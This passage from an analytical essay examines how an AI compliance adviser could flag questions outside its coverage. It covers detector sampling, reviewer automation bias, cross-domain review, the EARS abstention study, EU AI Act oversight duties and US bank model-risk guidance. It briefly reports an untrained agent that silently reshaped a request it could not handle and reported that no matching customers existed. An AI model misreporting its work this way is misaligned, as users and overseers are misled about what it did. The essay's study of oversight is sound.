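To find out what the detector missed, specialists have to review some of the answers to questions it did not flag. With the better detector, 9,320 questions go unflagged in a year, and 10 of them contain an uncovered interaction. A random sample of 300 has about a 72% chance of containing none of the ten. If reviewers find none in 300, the 95% upper confidence limit is 93 misses, which would mean the detector caught only 67% of the interactions. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the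 company would need to review about 2,400 answers.

A small sample is much better at exposing a bad detector. If the detector catches only half of the interactions, 100 go unflagged, and a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one of them. The company could therefore review a modest sample every year to look for serious detector failures, but a clean result would not prove that the detector works.

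Sampling some groups of unflagged questions more heavily can give a better estimate of missed interactions from the same number of reviews. Suppose 1,000 unflagged questions scored just below the threshold and 8,320 scored well below it. Specialists review 200 from the first group and 100 from the second. Each interaction they find then represents five in the first group or about 83 in the second. If they find two in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is ten missed interactions.

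This works well if most misses are near the threshold. But an uncovered interaction described in familiar words can score as low as an ordinary question, and if reviewers find none among 100 low-scoring questions, that group could still contain up to about 245. Grouping questions by pairs of domains as well as by score would make reviewers less likely to miss a whole type of interaction.

The estimate also depends on the reviewers. If they recognise only 70% of the interactions they read, the company has to divide the number they find by 0.7. It could measure this recognition rate by mixing in questions whose answers other specialists have already agreed on. Reviewers should not know which questions the detector flagged, or they may read the unflagged ones less carefully.

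### What reviewers do with flags and drafts

About one in 16 flags from the first detector is a real interaction, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 94% of the time and might never learn which dismissals were mistakes. With the second detector, about one flag in four is real, so a reviewer has more reason to read each one properly. The company should count the reviewer's errors as well as the detector's when it chooses a threshold, since reviewers who stop reading the flags undo the benefit of a high detection rate.

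The opposite danger is *automation bias*, the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A compliance reviewer might approve a fluent draft that omits an exception, or assume that an unflagged answer needs no thought. The paper analyzes who is legally required to counter this bias and does not measure how often it occurs.

In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the privacy association IAPP quotes a speaker who warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. That is an opinion, but the court records give it some support. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers cited invented cases in a court filing and then defended them, although they could have looked the cases up. The records do not show how often lawyers caught such errors before filing, so they cannot establish how well human review usually works.

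A company can test whether its reviewers catch more errors when they write a short answer of their own before opening the AI draft. It would prepare questions with agreed answers, along with AI drafts, some of which miss an exception in a second law. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would write their own answer first, and the others would start with the draft. The company would need about 80 faulty drafts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 60%.

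The company could test the effect of false alarms in the same way, by giving one group a queue in which 6% of the flags are real and another group a queue in which 28% are. Both queues should contain the same real cases. Otherwise, one group might do better only because its cases were easier.

Until it has such results, asking reviewers to write down their own answer before reading the draft seems a sensible precaution. This takes longer, but the record would also show when a reviewer changed their mind afterwards.

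### Who can review a question that crosses domains?

A flagged question about device law and export control has no obvious reviewer. Specialists in each domain can miss conflicts between their answers if they work separately. In the earlier invented example, device law gave the manufacturer 10 days to correct a dangerous fault, but the export licence for the corrected software took 30 days. The device specialist would write "correct the fault within 10 days", and the export specialist would write "get a licence first". Each answer would be right, but neither specialist would notice the conflict without reading the other's answer.

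The review therefore needs a step in which each specialist reads the other's conclusion and considers whether it changes their own. Each also needs access to the facts behind the other's conclusion. For example, a device specialist who doesn't know how long it takes to get a licence may see no problem with the advice "get a licence first".

A company might use a generalist to sort the flags before they reach the specialists. Suppose the generalist passes on 90% of the real interactions and 10% of the false alarms. Only 220 of the better detector's 680 flags would then reach the specialists. But the generalist would also dismiss 19 real interactions, raising the total missed from 10 to 29. The whole process would therefore catch 85.5% of real interactions, compared with 95% for the detector alone.

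Even qualified reviewers disagree. In *EARS*, a study of AI agents that explain why they decline a task, two experts independently judged each of 1,050 answers. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.718, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree on 60% of the answers by chance, this kappa means they agreed on about 89%. They settled their disagreements together. The questions were about one company's software, and I would expect less agreement on how laws interact.

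### Flags that give a reason

Reviewers can work faster if a flag explains what is wrong. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained agents to do this in an assistant for merchants who use Shopify, an online sales platform. A coordinating model receives each request and passes it to a smaller model that specialises in one kind of task. The smaller model either does the task or declines, choosing one of four reasons and adding a short explanation:

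| Reason | Example from the merchants' assistant | Possible equivalent in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Find customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale, with no sign of what indicates interest | Asking whether the heart monitor is "approved", without naming a law |
| Insufficient input | Find buyers of certain instruments, without identifying the products | Leaving out the device class |
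| Missing capability | Find male customers aged 30 to 50, when the system has no filters for sex or age | Asking about export control when the adviser does not cover it |
| Misrouting | A request that another agent has to handle first | Sending a data-protection question to a device-law agent |

Without this training, the smaller model often changed a request to fit what it could handle. When a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, it searched for customer tags containing those words, and the assistant reported that there were no such customers.

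To create the training data, human annotators first labelled 1,202 requests. The researchers used these to refine the instructions for four language models, which then labelled real requests. A request became an example of abstention only if all four models chose the same reason for abstaining. The final set had 13,853 examples, including 1,086 abstentions.

The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Merely describing the four reasons in the prompt raised the share to 70.5%. In a separate trial with 2,000 real requests from June 2026, human experts rated 84% of the new system's sessions as successful, compared with 71.5% of the old system's.

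Nearly all of the improvement came from the agent that selects groups of customers, which should have abstained on almost a quarter of its requests. The agent that answers questions about sales should have abstained on fewer than 2%, and the training made no real difference there. Experts agreed with 93% of the abstentions, but the agents abstained on only 70% of the requests they should have. At that rate, an adviser would answer 60 of the 200 uncovered interactions without flagging them.

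The researchers recommend training over having another model check every request, because checking 10 million requests a month would cost about $90,000, while training costs $3,293 once. This argument does not apply to the compliance adviser. At the same price of $0.009 per check, checking 10,000 questions a year would cost $90. Using all four models on every question would cost less than $2,000, which is little compared with the cost of a specialist's time.

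None of the four reasons describes an interaction between domains that no agent covers. "Misrouting" comes closest, but it applies only when another agent can handle the request. A device-law agent and an export-control agent could each correctly classify its own part as answerable, so neither would decline. The coordinator would have to detect the combination and needs a separate reason for it. Unsettled law also needs its own reason, because more research into the existing rules will not produce a definite answer.

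For a lawyer, a useful flag would name:

- the domains involved and the fact that brought in each one
- the pair of domains, or the link between two rules, that the system could not find
- the documents it searched
- any missing fact that could change the answer
- the specialists who should review the question together

In the flag for the cybersecurity shortcut, the lawyer might read that the AI Act makes the shortcut available to products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, that the system found no provision on whether that law covers medical devices, and that a specialist should check the law's scope. With only a confidence score of 71%, the lawyer would have to find all of this out.

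A detailed reason for a flag can also mislead the reviewer. If the system overlooks export control, a flag about device law and data protection may draw the reviewer's attention away from the encryption. Reviewers could list the relevant domains before reading the flag, for the same reason that they should answer before reading the draft.

### Which compliance advisers are high-risk?

The AI Act's duties on risk management, instructions, human oversight and accuracy apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its connection with a regulated product or because of its use. The heart monitor's diagnostic model may qualify through the product. The adviser that the manufacturer consults is a separate system and is normally neither a medical device nor a safety component of one.

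An adviser built into a product could be harder to classify. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that decides whether the monitor may sound an alarm could therefore qualify, though software that only checks whether the monitor may send data abroad probably would not.

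The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the sensitive uses in Annex III. General advice to companies on product law is not among them. But whether a "compliance assistant" falls under Annex III depends on how it is used rather than what it is called. An assistant that checks whether a bank may lend to someone could be assessing that person's credit, and one that checks employees' conduct against company rules could influence decisions about their jobs.

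The deadlines depend on the same distinction. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same dates. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A recital gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which the whole original Act was due to apply, which is consistent with Mondaq's description of a twelve-month delay for products.

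Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A company could meet this duty partly by teaching reviewers about automation bias and the detector's error rates. The article does not require the company to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

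A provider that sells an adviser covering four domains can foresee that customers will ask about several at once, even if it cannot foresee every interaction. A target such as "flag at least 95% of uncovered interactions and at most 5% of ordinary questions" would fit the testing duty well, but the article sets no numbers, and a provider could choose a different metric. The interactions the article mentions are between the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, not between the Act and other laws.

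According to *Recital 65*, providers should choose risk measures in light of the state of the art and, when relevant, involve outside experts. Recitals help people interpret a law but do not impose duties of their own. Still, if OOD detection became standard in compliance products, a provider that left it out might have to explain why its other measures were appropriate.

*Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires instructions for use to contain complete, correct and clear information. A provider that has never tested its adviser on device law and export control together would struggle to call its instructions complete if they left this out. This is an interpretation, because these general terms do not refer to combinations of laws.

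The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Flags would help because a reviewer must notice a bad answer before overriding it. The provider could also try to meet the duty in other ways, such as requiring a person to read every answer.

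Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the reviewers usually work for the deployer, which also decides how many flags each person handles. A warning in the interface will do little for a reviewer who has to clear 60 flags in a morning.

For certain biometric identification systems only, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions. For a cross-domain question, two specialists with different knowledge who read each other's conclusions would be more useful than two people repeating the same check.

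DATUREX GmbH's *Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity* reproduces Article 15, which requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy. The provider must declare the accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions. Like calibration, an overall accuracy figure can hide poor results on cross-domain questions. A separate figure for those questions would be more informative, but the article leaves the choice of metrics largely open. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

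Providers must also keep monitoring a high-risk system after it goes on sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Samples of unflagged answers would fit well in the plan. Article 9 requires the provider to use the monitoring data when it evaluates risks.

If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to tell the company about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

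### Guidance for US banks

Banks have long had guidance on *model risk*, the possibility of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement about models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

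The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance does not cover an adviser built on a language model. The agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls for such tools through their own risk management.

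The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A statistical detector that scores questions by their distance from the training data could meet this definition, even though the exclusion means that the adviser it protects does not. A program that follows citations using fixed rules would probably fall outside the definition too.

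Several of the recommendations would still suit a compliance adviser. Using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty, so banks should consider extra analysis and review their controls first. They should compare outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring as products and clients change. The guidance also covers risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. An adviser and a checker built on the same language model could share such risks.

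It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get changes made. Influence is easy to overlook in the review of flagged answers. Two specialists may correctly identify a conflict between laws, but their review achieves little if the sales team can ship the product anyway.

The guidance recommends testing models on data from outside the development sample and from other periods. Such tests happen before or between uses, whereas OOD detection examines each new case as it arrives. The texts compare as follows:

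| Text | Applies to | Status | Closest match to OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Required from the 2027 and 2028 dates | Tests against thresholds set in advance |
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Required from the same dates | Complete and clear instructions |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Required from the same dates | Enabling people to notice anomalies and override answers |
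| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Required from the same dates | Consistent accuracy, with declared metrics |
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Required now | Support for staff's AI literacy |
| Recital 65 | Providers of high-risk systems | Recommended | State-of-the-art measures against risk |
| US model-risk guidance | Mainly large banks, excluding generative AI | Recommended | Monitoring, and extra analysis of new uses |

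None of these provisions requires OOD detection by name. A provider could use a detector as evidence that it manages risks and supports oversight, but it would have to show that the detector works for its own product.

### Declaring the conditions in advance

Safety engineers declare the conditions under which a system should work, called its *operational design domain*, and treat its safety guarantees as valid only within them. For a self-driving car, the conditions might include certain roads, speeds and weather.

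The developers then write a *safety case*, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. They start with the hazards of the whole system and work out what each component must do to prevent them. People other than the developers test the trained model. After approval, a monitor checks whether the assumptions still hold while the system runs and records any violations. The developers also plan in advance what the system should do immediately after an alert, how they will assess its impact, and how they will fix the cause.

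Much of this could work for a compliance adviser. Its provider could declare the countries, domains and product types it covers, the date of the legal texts, the facts a user must supply, and the combinations of laws that specialists have tested. Software can easily check some of these conditions:

| Declared condition | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The law is current to a stated date | Compare the documents with official amendments | A new court ruling may change the meaning without changing the text |
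| The user has given the device class | Look for the fact and ask if it is missing | The user may give the wrong class |
| The question involves only covered domains | Identify the domains from the question | The system may overlook one, such as export control |
| Specialists have tested this combination | Look it up in a list | Different facts may produce a different interaction |
| The laws do not interact in an untested way | No direct check | Finding out requires the legal analysis itself |

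The comparison with cars does not hold for the last row. A sensor can measure rain even if the car cannot drive in it, but no instrument measures whether two laws interact. The adviser therefore has to use indirect signs, such as an untested pair of domains.

The boundary can also change overnight when the law is amended, as in July 2026. A detector that only examines questions will miss such a change. With a declared date, the system can stop giving definite answers about an amended provision until someone updates the system.

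Stopping is not always safe. A self-driving car can often pull over, and Article 14 refers to a system coming to a halt "in a safe state". But if the manufacturer has ten days to correct a dangerous fault in its heart monitors, and a specialist takes two weeks to review the question the adviser flagged, the answer will come too late. The provider should therefore declare how quickly someone will review a flagged question, and the adviser should put questions with a legal deadline first.
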